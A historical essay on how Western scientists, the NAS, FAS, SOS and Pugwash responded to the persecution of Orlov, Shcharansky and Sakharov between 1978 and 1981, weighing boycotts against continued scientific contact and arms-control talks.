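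The signers included 113 members of the NAS, 13 Nobel laureates, 18 past or present directors of major laboratories and past or present presidents of 20 major scientific organisations. Forty percent of the physics and mathematics departments at the University of California, Berkeley, signed, as did a quarter of the faculty at the California Institute of Technology. One of the laureates, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen, told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that the two cases were "the final straws".

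It is hard to know how much the pledge reduced cooperation. Bloembergen and the nineteen condensed-matter theorists had given up journeys they were about to make, but a mathematician with no plans to visit Moscow could sign without giving anything up. Twice as many laureates had signed the July cable as signed the pledge. Different groups collected the names, but some eminent scientists may have been readier to predict a loss of cooperation than to promise one. The pledge was personal, so it left the official exchanges in place, though being unable to recruit from two of the strongest physics faculties in the country would soon have affected them.

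Soviet officials replied in an international radio broadcast, saying that "American propaganda" had misled SOS and denouncing the "chauvinism" of supposing that Soviet science needed American help. Neither Orlov nor Shcharansky was freed until 1986.

### Second thoughts in 1979

A year after the trials, Physics Today asked physicists what they thought about exchanges. The condensed-matter group that had cancelled its Moscow symposium was preparing to attend a three-to-four-week workshop that autumn in Soviet Armenia, the republic whose academy had elected Orlov. "It was not [the group's] intention to end all relations", Abrahams said; its members had been responding to "a very dramatic moment".

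Leo Kadanoff of the University of Chicago, another of the nineteen, said they had felt bound to express their dismay at "what was then a fresh wound". He still disliked many Soviet policies, but thought collaboration was valuable enough to justify normal scientific relations. He said scientists had to "balance off" the value of contact against what they could gain by protest.

For Abrahams and Brinkman, at least, this was hardly a change of mind, since they were already trying to protect a 1979 meeting the day after they cancelled the 1978 one. Their plan worked. The delegation had cancelled a symposium at three days' notice over the conduct of Orlov's trial, and about a year later its members were arranging a longer visit. As with the NAS cable of 1973, a protest that named a scientist did not end contact. But a protest with a foreseeable end gave the Soviet authorities little reason to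 release anyone, because they could wait it out.

Pines, who chaired the American side of the official working group on physics, said that its members held a "broad spectrum of opinion" but agreed that organised boycotts were "not the most suitable response". Some had attended dissident and refusenik seminars while in the Soviet Union on working group business, but only as private individuals. The group's busy programme for 1979 included eight weeks on particle theory in Aspen, Colorado, with about twelve participants from each country, and three weeks of mathematical physics in the Soviet Union. Abrahams did not expect a full return to the old relations, and thought the protests would affect how Americans behaved on exchanges and what they hoped to get from them.

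SOS opposed any expansion of contact and objected to what it saw as a one-way flow of technology in fields where the United States was well ahead, but it did not demand an end to all contact either. Its disagreement with Pines was therefore narrower than the word "boycott" suggests, and was mainly over whether scientists should make organised, public commitments or decide case by case.

Emigrants from the Soviet Union tended to favour more pressure. The nuclear physicist Sergei Polikanov, one of the six who wrote about Orlov's prison papers, had sent Brezhnev a "not very polite" letter after Orlov's trial and received a one-way exit visa in September 1978. He told the magazine that it was extremely important to restrict cooperation "on a large scale", but left the details to the Americans. Edward Lozansky, who had emigrated in 1977, pointed out that the Soviet government hand-picked the scientists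 it sent abroad, so they had more influence at home than their American hosts might suppose. If so, they were the right people to press about Orlov, and few Westerners met them more often than the leaders of Pugwash.

### What Pugwash was working on

The Pugwash newsletter of January 1978 did not mention Orlov or Shcharansky, although both had been in custody for most of a year. It did cover human rights in its report of a symposium on militarism held in Oslo in November 1977. One paper dealt with "institutional terrorism" in Chile. Some participants proposed an embargo on arms and "repression technology" for the police of countries that grossly violated human rights, and a United Nations agency to make sanctions more effective, but the symposium as a whole did not endorse these proposals. The list of participants included an East German and a Hungarian but no Soviet scientist. The same issue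 carried a statement by the Dutch Pugwash group against NATO's deployment of the neutron bomb, so a national group could use the newsletter to criticise its own side's policy.

Pugwash came closest to addressing Orlov's case in April 1978, a month before the trial, at a symposium in Zakopane, Poland. The symposium was about European security after the Belgrade conference, where governments had reviewed the Helsinki Final Act. Kaplan raised human rights, calling it a "vexing question" whose repercussions threatened scientific collaboration "in Europe and elsewhere", according to the abstract of his paper in the May 1978 Pugwash newsletter. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist on the Executive Committee, complained that authorities in some countries stopped scientists from accepting invitations abroad, but he often blamed "bureaucratic inertia". Marian Dobrosielski, a Polish participant,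 said that attempts to justify interference in a country's internal affairs would be "in vain".

The participants agreed that pursuing peace and cooperation through détente would help to consolidate and extend human rights "for all peoples". This reversed Sakharov's reasoning by presenting human rights as a result of détente. The statement was general, and nothing in it need have troubled the two Soviet participants. It did not mention that the Soviet authorities were holding a physicist for monitoring the agreement under discussion.

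In the weeks before the sentence, Pugwash was busy with nuclear and chemical weapons. About thirty experts met in Toronto from 4 to 7 May to discuss the danger of nuclear war by the year 2000. NZPA-Reuter's *Experts agree chances are high of nuclear war* reported that Georgi Arbatov of the Soviet Academy was among those who answered questions at a press conference. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, joined the participants for an afternoon and evening. Some of the Pugwash leadership then went to Utah, where the US Army showed its plant for destroying old nerve gas to a Pugwash workshop, the first group of foreign nationals to see it.

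The visit was an achievement, and the kind of work that Pugwash's defenders feared losing, but the plant was American. The previous summer the chemical weapons group had inspected a pesticide factory in West Germany, and it still hoped to visit one in eastern Europe. Its report on the German factory bears on Sakharov's argument that disarmament needs an open society. The group concluded that if a factory switched to making highly toxic agents, this would soon become common knowledge, because workers moved between plants, and unions and health authorities kept watch. A West German participant, D. Borrmann, added that the company would have to publish its plans so that the public could object. Such safeguards are much weaker in a country that imprisons people for collecting and publishing information about their government.

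After the trials, the Executive Committee met at the annual conference in Varna, Bulgaria, in September, and again in Geneva in December. In his editorial in the Pugwash newsletter of January 1979, Kaplan recalled Varna only for its warm climate. The Geneva meeting followed a workshop on preventing international crises, where participants studied the Cuban missile crisis and the effects of stress on leaders. Their report warned against dividing people into "heroes and villains" and advised that crisis management should be "analytical rather than polemical". People who thought this way understandably disliked public denunciation, but the advice was about leaders on the brink of war and does not obviously apply to a letter about a prisoner.

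In March 1979 the committee met in Baden, Austria, and approved a statement on disarmament and development for a United Nations conference. That May, in a Pugwash newsletter editorial headed "Are we heard?", Kaplan replied to correspondents who doubted whether such statements had any effect. He pointed to guidelines on scientific cooperation between rich and poor countries, which Pugwash had drafted over the previous year and developing countries had partly adopted in their own proposals. He did not mention the argument then dividing American physicists over scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union.

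Kaplan's editorials do not record whether any member had asked the Council to take up Orlov or Shcharansky. None of the American physicists who led the cancellations or sat on the SOS executive committee belonged to the Council. But the NAS, whose delegation had refused to go to Moscow, jointly sponsored the American Pugwash group, so that group almost certainly knew of the protest. Rotblat, Kaplan and Feld attended the Geneva and Baden workshops with Markov and had at least two chances to speak to him privately about Orlov, but the editorials and workshop reports do not show whether they did.

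## Sakharov's exile in 1980 and the boycotts that followed

Andropov had wanted Sakharov out of Moscow since at least November 1975. On 22 January 1980, police stopped the Academy of Sciences car taking Sakharov to work, and KGB officers got in and ordered the driver to go to the chief prosecutor's office. There a deputy prosecutor, Alexander Rekunkov, read out a decree stripping Sakharov of his three titles of Hero of Socialist Labour and all his other state awards. According to *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 1980), Rekunkov asked for the medals back, and Sakharov wrote on the decree that he refused because he had earned them. Rekunkov then told him that he would have to live in Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. A special plane flew him there the same day with Bonner, who chose to go with him.

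In Gorky, a prosecutor named Perelygin explained the terms of Sakharov's exile. Police would keep him under open surveillance, and he had to report to them every ten days. He could not leave the city, meet foreigners or "criminal elements", or write to or telephone anyone abroad. The last ban covered scientific correspondence as well as letters to his and Bonner's children and grandchildren. The couple had three rooms in a furnished flat with no telephone, and a woman who called herself the owner lived in the fourth.

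After the first few days the police let hardly anyone except two Gorky residents visit Sakharov. They flew one Moscow friend, the mathematician Yuri Shikhanovich, straight home, and when Sakharov and Bonner went to the police post to ask about him, officers threw them to the floor. Fellow physicists had easier access. On 11 April Vitaly Ginzburg, the head of Sakharov's department at the Lebedev Physics Institute, arrived at a day's notice with two colleagues, one of whom stayed and worked with Sakharov all day. Soviet representatives were telling foreigners that Sakharov could carry on with his research, and visits like this made that partly true. But the official censors refused to approve three papers he had submitted the day before his arrest, and he said he had no use for a "golden cage".

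Sakharov was exiled without a trial. The published decree dealt only with his awards, and officials never showed him an exile order or told him how long the exile would last. The Moscow Helsinki Group objected that published Soviet law had no provision for exile by administrative order, and Sakharov demanded an open trial. Shcharansky had been charged with treason, and the Western scientists who protested on his behalf could not check the charge. The Soviet press now accused Sakharov of passing secrets too, but no prosecutor had charged him.

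Sakharov believed that his condemnation of the invasion of Afghanistan a month earlier had prompted the decision to exile him, though he suspected the authorities had prepared it long before. The US government was already cutting contacts with the Soviet Union in response to the invasion, which makes it harder to interpret what American institutions did next.

### What American scientists stopped

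Philip Handler, the president of the NAS, heard the news in China, where he was negotiating an exchange agreement. In testimony on 31 January, printed in the U.S. Congress' *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980), he said he was "sorely pressed to find any justification for merely proceeding as usual", but he wanted to keep the exchange arrangements in place so that the two academies could resume exchanges when conditions improved.

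Handler also told Congress there was reason to think his 1973 cable to Keldysh had given Sakharov "some small measure of protection". The copy he submitted is dated 8 September, when that year's newspaper campaign against Sakharov was already ending, so the cable could have done little to stop the campaign, though it may still have discouraged an arrest.

On 25 February 1980 the NAS council voted 10 to 3 to suspend all bilateral symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives with the Soviet Academy for six months. Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980) reported that some of the three who voted against apparently wanted firmer measures, such as a year's suspension. The decision cancelled a March conference at the University of Arizona on the interaction of laser beams with matter, to which the organisers had invited 20 Americans and 15 Soviet scientists. It also stopped three other meetings,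 which The Christian Science Monitor's *US Scientists toughen stance on Soviet 'rights' violations* described as planning meetings for that summer.

The council left individual scientists to decide by their own consciences whether to visit. The NAS programme normally sent about 30 people a year in each direction, for a total of 100 person-months each way. Handler would not stop these visits, but he did not encourage them. When a scientist due to leave for the Soviet Union telephoned to ask what Handler would do, he replied that he would not go. He reminded Congress that the American hosts and travellers were all volunteers, so neither Congress nor the NAS could run the programme without them. The programme shrank by at least the four cancelled meetings, but how much further is unclear because there is no comparable figure for individual visits.

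The suspension may also have applied to the kind of talks that Pugwash held. In September 1979 Handler and Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Soviet Academy, had tentatively agreed to set up a joint working group on arms control and disarmament. Read literally, the ban on new initiatives covered this group.

The NAS acted in line with government policy. The State Department was postponing high-level exchanges and reviewing the rest case by case, and Handler said his academy agreed. President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, reported that the government had put off three high-level meetings and held back a piece of equipment for research on power generation. In the House, George Brown introduced a resolution calling for a one-year halt to official and nonessential travel, with an exception for individual conscience. Soviet officials could therefore treat the NAS suspension as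 one more sanction over Afghanistan, although the council gave Sakharov's exile as its reason.

SOS, the campaign for Orlov and Shcharansky, also took up Sakharov's case and asked more of individuals. Pripstein told the Monitor that SOS would invite scientists throughout the world to stop cooperating with the Soviet Union for six months from 12 May, the fourth anniversary of the Moscow Helsinki Group. (The newspaper mistook it for the anniversary of the Helsinki accords.) The stricter SOS pledge of 1979 ran until the Soviet authorities released both prisoners, so a scientist unwilling to give up Soviet contacts for perhaps a decade might still agree to a six-month moratorium. The Soviet authorities could wait for the moratorium to end, but Pripstein hoped that several simultaneous protests might improve Sakharov's position.

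### The FAS pledge and its exemption for Pugwash

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) used a method it had proposed in 1976, after Stone's visit to Moscow. A scientist "adopted" a persecuted colleague abroad and refused some form of cooperation with that colleague's government until it restored his rights. In *FAS Adopts Sakharov* (1980), FAS suggested a particular person for general adoption for the first time. Scientists who signed the pledge would refuse to take part in "official bilateral scientific exchange with the Soviet government", at home or in the Soviet Union, until Sakharov's internal exile ended. The pledge covered less than the SOS moratorium but had no fixed end.

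The FAS boycott did not cover personal contacts or the exchange of reprints. FAS also exempted contacts "aimed at diplomatic solutions of war and peace issues" and gave Pugwash conferences as its example. It reasoned that such contacts could become more important as the cold war worsened.

Strictly speaking, Pugwash hardly needed the exemption, since its conferences were multilateral. But the Soviet participants came through the Soviet Academy, whose ruling Presidium had censured Sakharov on 28 January for acting "against the interests of our country". A signer might well have wondered whether meeting them broke the pledge, and FAS made clear that it did not. The exemption carries some weight because FAS had campaigned for Soviet colleagues for years, and its director had seen at the 1973 conference how Soviet delegates took orders.

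The FAS exemption let scientists attend, but it did not excuse them from protesting. In the same statement, FAS said it mattered that some scientists attend and protest while others protested by staying away. By that standard, a Pugwash participant did his share if he went and raised Sakharov's case, but not if he went and said nothing.

To show that the pledge had support, FAS polled 1,280 members of the NAS. About 260 replied within eight days, and 75 percent of them chose the pledge. The Monitor, reporting preliminary results, put the figure at two-thirds. Half were ready to go further and cut off all federally funded exchange until Sakharov was free. Members who cared about the case were probably quicker to reply, and those who chose the pledge made up only about 15 percent of everyone polled. The published list was varied, and included Noam Chomsky, Milton Friedman and Robert Marshak,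 who had missed Markov's birthday celebration because of Orlov.

Opinion had begun to harden before the exile. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) polled 100 of its officials. Only 17 percent wanted to keep scientific exchange out of the matter, while 27 percent favoured cancelling all government-funded exchange for a significant period.

### The Hamburg Forum

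The Helsinki Final Act had called for a meeting of leading scientists from the 35 signatory states. This Scientific Forum opened in Hamburg on 18 February 1980, less than four weeks after Sakharov's exile, but the argument about attending had started earlier. In January, Physics Today published an exchange between Handler, who was to lead the American delegation, and Valentin Turchin, who had emigrated and taught computer science in New York.

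In his letter, which the U.S. Congress reprinted, Turchin distinguished the Forum from ordinary scientific conferences. He thought even a mild resolution about a prisoner was a gain at an ordinary conference, because the conference existed for another purpose. He called the Forum "essentially a political event", meant to approve a process under which the Soviet authorities had imprisoned Orlov for monitoring their promises. Scientists who attended would lend their reputations to it. He expected a weak resolution at best, after which Soviet newspapers would announce that the world's scientists supported cooperation and non-interference. He concluded that there should be no Forum while Orlov and the other Helsinki monitors were in prison. His reasoning also cast doubt on attending Pugwash conferences, which were about politics too.

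Handler accepted that Soviet newspapers might say such things, but said the Soviet scientists in the room would know better. He wrote that the people boycotting exchanges "arm those of us in position to communicate their concerns", because he could point to them when he spoke to Soviet officials. But he also warned that "if we stop talking, we will have given up."

The exile made it harder to justify attending the Forum in Hamburg. Handler told Congress that the Canadians were seriously considering staying away and that the British would do whatever the Americans did. He decided to go, but not on Soviet terms. The previous autumn, the leader of the Soviet delegation, Dzhermen Gvishiani, had proposed that they discuss only the scientific topics on the agenda, and Handler had replied that the science was "mere substrate for the real agenda". His delegation included two Nobel laureates in chemistry,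 Paul Flory and Christian Anfinsen, who were among the first signers of the FAS pledge. Because the Forum was multilateral, the two could refuse official exchanges with the Soviet government and still confront its delegates there.

In his opening address, Handler named Orlov, Kovalev and Shcharansky, along with two refuseniks, and ended by quoting Sakharov. Handler warned that thousands of American scientists were refusing to work with Soviet colleagues and that more would follow. The head of the Italian delegation told the Soviet delegates that he could not go home and report that no one had discussed the dissidents because they were not on the agenda. Forty-nine delegates from twelve Western countries cabled Brezhnev, urging him to let Sakharov choose between returning to Moscow and leaving the Soviet Union.

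The Soviet and East German delegates replied that full freedom of exchange would be possible only under complete disarmament. Sakharov had argued the reverse in his Nobel lecture, saying that disarmament required openness.

After an all-night session that ended at 5 a.m. on 3 March, all the delegations agreed on a final statement. It described respect for human rights as "one of the foundations" of better scientific cooperation, but it did not mention Sakharov. Chemical and Engineering News, an American trade magazine, reported that the Soviet delegates seemed to have instructions to bring home an agreement, while the Western delegates preferred no agreement to one that left out human rights. This gave the Westerners leverage. Western members of Pugwash could have bargained in the same way whenever their Soviet colleagues wanted a joint statement, at the risk of having no statement at all.

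Turchin had been roughly right about the text, which was a general statement like those Soviet delegates had signed before. Handler himself said that whatever pride he could muster was "modest indeed". Turchin had also feared that attendance would look like acceptance, but that seems unlikely after two weeks of protests that named individuals. The Soviet delegation stayed to the end. But the Soviet government had a large stake in the Helsinki agreements, and its delegates might have walked out of a Pugwash meeting more readily.

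### Leverage, solidarity and legitimacy

Flory based his case for boycotts on his experience of threatening one. He had written repeatedly to Aleksandrov about imprisoned scientists and received no answer. In July 1978 he wrote that he might withdraw as the opening speaker at a large conference in Tashkent. This time people telephoned from Moscow, and the first vice-president of the Soviet Academy visited him at Stanford and offered "all conceivable inducements". The vice-president would not help the prisoners, so Flory and seven other invited American lecturers stayed away. Flory concluded that Soviet officials minded isolation far more than protest, because their science depended on the West for new ideas and their scientists longed for foreign contact. The officials probably did mind isolation, but the Soviet Academy gave up Flory's lecture rather than help a prisoner.

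Herman Feshbach, the president of the American Physical Society, thought scientists had less leverage than before. The head of the Soviet state committee for science had resigned at the time of Sakharov's exile. Feshbach took both events as signs that hard-liners were gaining ground and that the leadership cared less about scientific collaboration. He told Congress that a boycott by scientists would be "an ineffective gesture" beside a grain embargo and a boycott of the Olympics.

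Events in March gave Flory a little support. The Soviet Academy could expel a member by a two-thirds vote, and Bonner feared that it would expel her husband at its General Assembly on 4 March. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) released its poll a week beforehand to try to prevent this. The Academy told Sakharov that he was "relieved of the duty of attending" and did not discuss his case. According to FAS, some senior Soviet scientists had planned to stay away from the assembly because they feared that Western colleagues would ostracise them if the Academy expelled him. But the leadership may never have intended to hold a vote. The dispute over whether boycotts helped Sakharov in the long run continued after his release.

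Turchin also argued that Western concessions discredited the doves in the Kremlin and firmness helped them, because in his view the doves were simply the officials who most expected the West to hit back. Western supporters of détente assumed that goodwill would strengthen the doves. He proposed suspending all contacts for a year, by public agreement and not by government order, and then deciding whether to continue based on Soviet behaviour.

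Others were moved by solidarity with Sakharov as well as by what a boycott might achieve. Samuel Rosen, a New York ear surgeon, resigned from the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences the day after the exile, saying that if he were in Russia he would stand "shoulder to shoulder" with Sakharov. FAS felt a kinship with Sakharov because its founders had helped build the American atomic bomb and had drawn many of the same conclusions from the experience, so it saw defending him as defending itself.

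Scientists also visited the Soviet Union out of solidarity. In February and March 1979 two American physicists, Bernard Cooper and John Parmentola, met refuseniks in Moscow and Leningrad after the Soviet authorities initially denied them visas. They took part in the Sunday seminar, which now met in Brailovsky's flat. Their hosts complained that American scientists had done less for human rights since the 1978 trials, and cited exchange agreements that the US government and the NAS had just signed. The refuseniks objected to these official agreements but wanted the visitors to come. FAS took a similar position a year later.

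Flory also objected to the terms of the meetings. Soviet officials chose who travelled, the KGB had to clear them, and people with mediocre scientific records often came instead of those the organisers had invited. He wanted American scientists to insist that secret police stay out of meetings, that delegates be chosen on scientific merit alone and that the Soviet authorities let invited scientists accept. Pugwash could not have met these conditions, because its Soviet participants were officially chosen. Feshbach was willing to keep meeting without such guarantees, provided that the Americans stated their disapproval explicitly at the conferences and in the committees that organised them.

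### Colleagues, knowledge and the danger of war

Victor Weisskopf, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had first worked in the Soviet Union in 1932, made the fullest case to Congress against breaking off relations. He said that the Soviet scientists who took part in exchanges mostly did basic research, and that many secretly had considerable sympathy for Sakharov. Unlike the open dissidents, he argued, they might have some influence if the regime changed for the better. He warned that a boycott would cut Americans off from "one of the best elements of Soviet society", people who had played no part in the exile.

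Bonner answered this harshly in an open letter of 9 February, which appears in A Chronicle of Current Events. She wrote that Soviet scientists were silent about her husband and that their Western colleagues should not mistake this silence for protest. She believed the authorities had not ordered a smear campaign because they wanted Westerners to keep making contact "with silent people". She invited her husband's Soviet colleagues to visit him in Gorky, since the rules barred him only from seeing foreigners and "criminal elements". Ginzburg's visit two months later suggests that some of them wanted to go but needed official consent.

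Weisskopf also thought that a break would deprive Americans of useful knowledge. He admitted that Soviet science gained more from the exchanges, but said that it had started new lines of work in a few important fields, such as nuclear fusion. Flory was less impressed. He estimated that the Soviet Union employed more than a million people in science, and said that they produced very few of the advances that changed a field. Fusion is an awkward example for anyone defending normal relations, because Sakharov and his teacher Igor Tamm had proposed the magnetic confinement used in the tokamak, the most successful Soviet design, and the authorities now forbade Sakharov to write to foreign physicists at all.

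The danger of nuclear war mattered most for Pugwash. Weisskopf argued that scientific relations left room to discuss political issues "even during times of stress", as Pugwash had shown in the past. Turchin responded to such arguments that oppression at home and aggression abroad were two aspects of the same Soviet policy, so the only hope for a secure peace was the success of the human rights movement. He may have been right about the long run, but the superpowers still had to avoid a war in the meantime, with the Soviet government as it was. That was a good reason to keep arms control talks open, as FAS did, but it did not justify silence about Sakharov while they went on, and neither Handler nor Feshbach, who both opposed a general boycott, thought that it did.

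### What Sakharov asked of scientists

Sakharov wrote from Gorky that thermonuclear war was the main threat to mankind and that preventing it took priority over other international problems. He supported SALT II, the strategic arms treaty that the United States had signed but not ratified. He nevertheless favoured boycotts. In his essay "The Responsibility of Scientists" he wrote that it was permissible and often necessary to resort to "the interruption of scientific contacts or other types of boycotts" to protect innocent people. In another text from his exile he called for defending the victims of repression by diplomacy and "energetic public pressure, including boycotts".

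Sakharov wanted "carefully thought out and organized actions" but did not say which contacts scientists should break, so he might have accepted or rejected the FAS exemption for Pugwash. He had changed his mind about the Moscow Olympics. In 1978 he had suggested that teams go on condition that the Soviet authorities release prisoners the teams had adopted. On 26 April 1980, with Soviet troops in Afghanistan, he supported a full boycott. He argued that people who wanted to keep sport out of politics should stay away, because every competitor and spectator would be taking part indirectly in the war.

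Sakharov thought that Western scientists had a duty to speak out because they could do so without being sent to a labour camp. In Makhachkala, the capital of Soviet Dagestan, Vazif Meilanov protested alone against Sakharov's exile, and the authorities arrested him within minutes. Three writers who signed a letter for Sakharov lost their membership of the Writers' Union. Some Western intellectuals believed that scientists should keep out of politics, but Sakharov replied that defending prisoners was not a struggle for power.

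Sakharov asked less of Soviet scientists. He wrote that honest professional work was essential, and that those who could not risk open dissent should at least take a public stand for persecuted colleagues. Instead, Orlov's colleagues had secretly expelled him from the Armenian Academy of Sciences, while members of the Soviet Academy ignored what was happening. Some scientists who conformed said they were protecting their institutes, but Sakharov thought this was usually a pretext. Others conformed for their careers, or for the chance to travel abroad, "a major lure in a closed country such as ours". The Soviet scientists who attended Pugwash conferences had that chance, and they would have risked losing it by speaking up for Sakharov.

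## What Pugwash said in public in 1980 and 1981

By exempting Pugwash from its boycott, FAS protected talks like those Pugwash had just held in Geneva. Those talks, on 19 and 20 January 1980, brought together 33 people from 19 countries to discuss nuclear forces in Europe. They ended two days before the police stopped Sakharov's car in Moscow.

The Executive Committee had called the meeting on 16 December, four days after NATO decided to put new American missiles in western Europe. The meeting was a very good opportunity to put a question to the Soviet leadership, because its four Soviet participants were Moisei Markov; Valentin Falin, a former ambassador who sat on the party's Central Committee; Mikhail Milstein, a retired general; and Vladimir Pavlichenko, the organising secretary of the Soviet Pugwash Committee.

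### Two newsletters from 1980

Pugwash also campaigned in public, as Kaplan's editorial in its January 1980 newsletter shows. Before NATO's missile decision, his office had sent factual material to Pugwash groups in NATO countries to use with politicians and the press. The groups argued that both alliances should halt their new missiles and start the negotiations Brezhnev had offered. The Netherlands then refused to take the missiles for at least two years, and Belgium said it would review its acceptance after six months. Kaplan thought that the credit due to Pugwash "may not be negligible". Although the campaign asked both sides to stop, it worked through parliaments and newspapers, so it could put much more pressure on NATO governments than on the Soviet one.

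Kaplan ended his editorial by asking readers to keep to the essential issues in "a cool and rational way befitting of scientists", and not to let their vision be blurred by the "hot emotionalism" that had taken hold of much of the public, the media and some political leaders. He was more probably thinking of Afghanistan than rebuking people who were angry about Sakharov. He referred to "the intervening events" in Afghanistan without mentioning that the Soviet army had invaded. The issue reports a death on 22 January, the day Sakharov was exiled, so it went to press on or after that day, but Kaplan may have written his editorial earlier.

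The Executive Committee's statement on the workshop was even vaguer. The committee blamed "recent developments in the international situation" for the breakdown of negotiations between the two alliances and said the participants wanted the talks resumed.

The same four Soviet participants returned to Geneva for a second workshop from 11 to 13 April, when Sakharov had been in Gorky for eleven weeks. Workshop participants spent several hours negotiating one paragraph, which proposed that neither side should change the balance of nuclear forces in Europe while talks were being prepared or held. They also discussed the setbacks to détente, "including events in South-West Asia", a phrase that again avoided naming Afghanistan.

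Sakharov's name does not appear in the January issue or in the Pugwash newsletter of April 1980. This does not cover the whole year, because Pugwash also published issues in July and October, and its Council met in August at the annual conference in Breukelen, the Netherlands.

The April issue does show that the leadership could take up a matter when a member asked. E. E. Galal, an Egyptian member of the Executive Committee, wrote on behalf of the African Pugwash group to ask the committee to deal urgently with a suspected South African nuclear test. The committee asked Rotblat and the American physicist Bernard Feld to investigate. They reported in the same issue that the flash seen by an American satellite was more likely a false signal than an explosion. A suspected bomb test was more clearly Pugwash's subject than a physicist's exile, but a member could have used the same simple procedure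 to ask the committee to look into Sakharov's case.

Individuals also wrote more freely in the newsletter than the committee did. A paper by Galal set out the Soviet and Western accounts of Afghanistan side by side, including the Western view that Soviet troops had imposed a government against the will of the people. A few pages earlier, Rotblat congratulated Dorothy Hodgkin, the British chemist who was president of Pugwash, on her seventieth birthday. He admired the small number of scientists with the courage to "speak out against iniquities and social injustice", but did not give a Soviet example.

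### Whether disarmament needed an open society

Rotblat and Francesco Calogero gave the April workshop a reason to carry on in bad times. If an arms agreement benefits both sides, they argued, a government that abandons the talks because of "extraneous international developments" harms itself as well as its opponent, and implies that only the opponent stood to gain. This is a good argument against suspending negotiations, but it does not settle whether participants should mention a prisoner, since they could do that and go on negotiating.

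Sakharov thought disarmament needed an open society, so he would not have called repression "extraneous". Pugwash's technical work partly answered him, though no participant presented it that way. If satellites could check what a state possessed, a treaty would depend less on that state's journalists and emigrants.

In the week after the workshop, 31 people met in Avignon to consider an international satellite agency, which the French president had proposed in 1978. They thought that industrial countries could build a useful system in five to seven years without help from either superpower, and that the satellites would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion. The system's optical cameras would pick out details about three metres across and photograph a chosen area every four or five days. It could monitor airfields, ships, fortified positions and large weapons test ranges.

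The same experts said that no satellite would reveal ordinary industrial processes inside existing buildings, the infiltration of men, or the purpose of any building or vehicle with several possible uses. Camouflage could also defeat some of the instruments.

A year later the Pugwash group on chemical weapons faced the same limit. Governments were moving towards a plan in which each state would declare its stocks and factories, and inspectors would check the declarations. Julian Perry Robinson, a British specialist, and Karlheinz Lohs, an East German chemist, pointed out in the Pugwash newsletter of July 1981 that inspectors would verify only what a state had chosen to declare. Conversely, a state might honestly declare a few old shells while its opponents went on believing it had a large modern arsenal. The group suggested, among other things, letting foreign observers stay to watch the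 destruction of stockpiles.

Sakharov's argument was therefore stronger for some weapons than for others. Satellites could count missile launchers in a closed country, but they could do little to detect nerve gas made inside an ordinary chemical plant, where a worker free to talk might be the best safeguard.

### The 1981 case for discretion

In May 1981 thirty people, many of them Pugwash veterans, met at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, to discuss the organisation's future. The July newsletter printed fifteen of their papers, which contain the fullest defence of discretion that Pugwash leaders published in these years, as well as several objections to it.

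Rotblat wrote two of the papers. In the first he defended the rule that participants represented only themselves. He admitted that some came with instructions, and that some countries chose people who held official views. But nobody said so in meetings, and he thought this pretence was valuable because a participant could not reject a proposal by saying that it conflicted with his brief. He had to argue against it, and sometimes both sides gave way and reached an agreement.

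Rotblat's claim is the best answer in the newsletters to Sakharov's complaint about functionaries. It accepts Sakharov's description of them but holds that they behave better when they have to pose as individuals. The paper by Vasily Emelyanov, of the Soviet Pugwash Committee, does little to support this. He devoted much of it to a speech by Brezhnev on the peaceful aims of Soviet policy, and urged Pugwash to concentrate on peace and disarmament. But Emelyanov was writing for print, and Rotblat's claim was about closed discussions.

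Rotblat also gave two examples of how informality had kept Pugwash's talks going. An American–Soviet committee on arms control, whose members were closer to their governments, had grown out of Pugwash. It stopped abruptly when the Vietnam war became serious, while Pugwash continued its talks and helped in attempts to negotiate a settlement. After the invasion of Afghanistan, many American scientific bodies suspended relations with the Soviet Union, and he thought Pugwash was "perhaps the only group to keep the debate going". If Pugwash had consisted of delegates from those bodies, it would have had to stop too.

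He then pointed out that FAS had exempted Pugwash from its boycott over what he called "the dissidents issue", and took this as recognition of "our special status". He did not mention that FAS also wanted some attendees to protest.

In his second paper, Rotblat considered whether Pugwash should "go public", a question as old as the organisation. In December 1957 Bertrand Russell had wanted open meetings, but the physicist Leo Szilard wanted them closed. Szilard won, and Russell later came to agree with him. Rotblat thought that an audience would encourage speeches, and that reporters would print any half-baked idea and name the person who raised it. Pugwash had tried inviting science writers as observers, and some of them had talked so much that they annoyed the participants. Rotblat wanted to keep the working sessions closed, hold more public meetings alongside them, and leave the rule on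 official statements unchanged.

Rotblat was convinced that Western governments would limit the arms race only if public opinion forced them to, and he wanted Pugwash to give the new mass movements reliable facts. Some participants in a Geneva workshop that same month were uneasy about such pressure because it fell so unequally on western and eastern Europe. The worry applies to Sakharov's case too. If public pressure moved governments, a Soviet prisoner needed it from abroad, because his own countrymen could not safely provide it.

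Calogero wrote that Pugwash worked by consensus and depended on "the capital of mutual trust" that this had built up. In some countries, he argued, an eminent scientist could criticise his own government in front of foreigners and still influence its policy, while in others this was "quite impossible". Pugwash therefore risked appearing biased "by omission if not by commission" whenever it issued public statements. He expected repeated public stands to destroy the organisation, even when everyone agreed with them, and he considered the likely reward, "a few headlines in a few newspapers", trivial compared with what discreet contacts could achieve.

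Calogero had described how a double standard could arise without anyone intending it. Members can agree to criticise a Western government, because its citizens can safely join in, but not the Soviet Union, because Soviet citizens would have to object. After a few years the public record becomes one-sided, although each statement in it may be fair. His remedy was to make fewer statements of any kind. This is consistent, but it works only if the leaders also hold back when they are angry with a Western government.

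He wrote that working through Pugwash multiplied a person's influence on world affairs many times over, but that even then it remained "marginal, perhaps negligible". This was an awkward admission, because he was arguing that the influence was worth a good deal of silence.

William Epstein, a disarmament specialist in New York, thought that discretion had failed. He wanted the widest possible publicity for Pugwash's work because he believed that Pugwash could not succeed unless the arms race stopped, and that only public opinion could make governments stop it. But he was writing about weapons and said nothing about prisoners. The Dutch lawyer Bert Röling did say that human rights were a field in which Pugwash "should be active", but he kept to weapons in his own paper and hoped that others would deal with human rights. None of the other fourteen papers took human rights as its subject, and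 the symposium's list of recommendations does not mention the topic.

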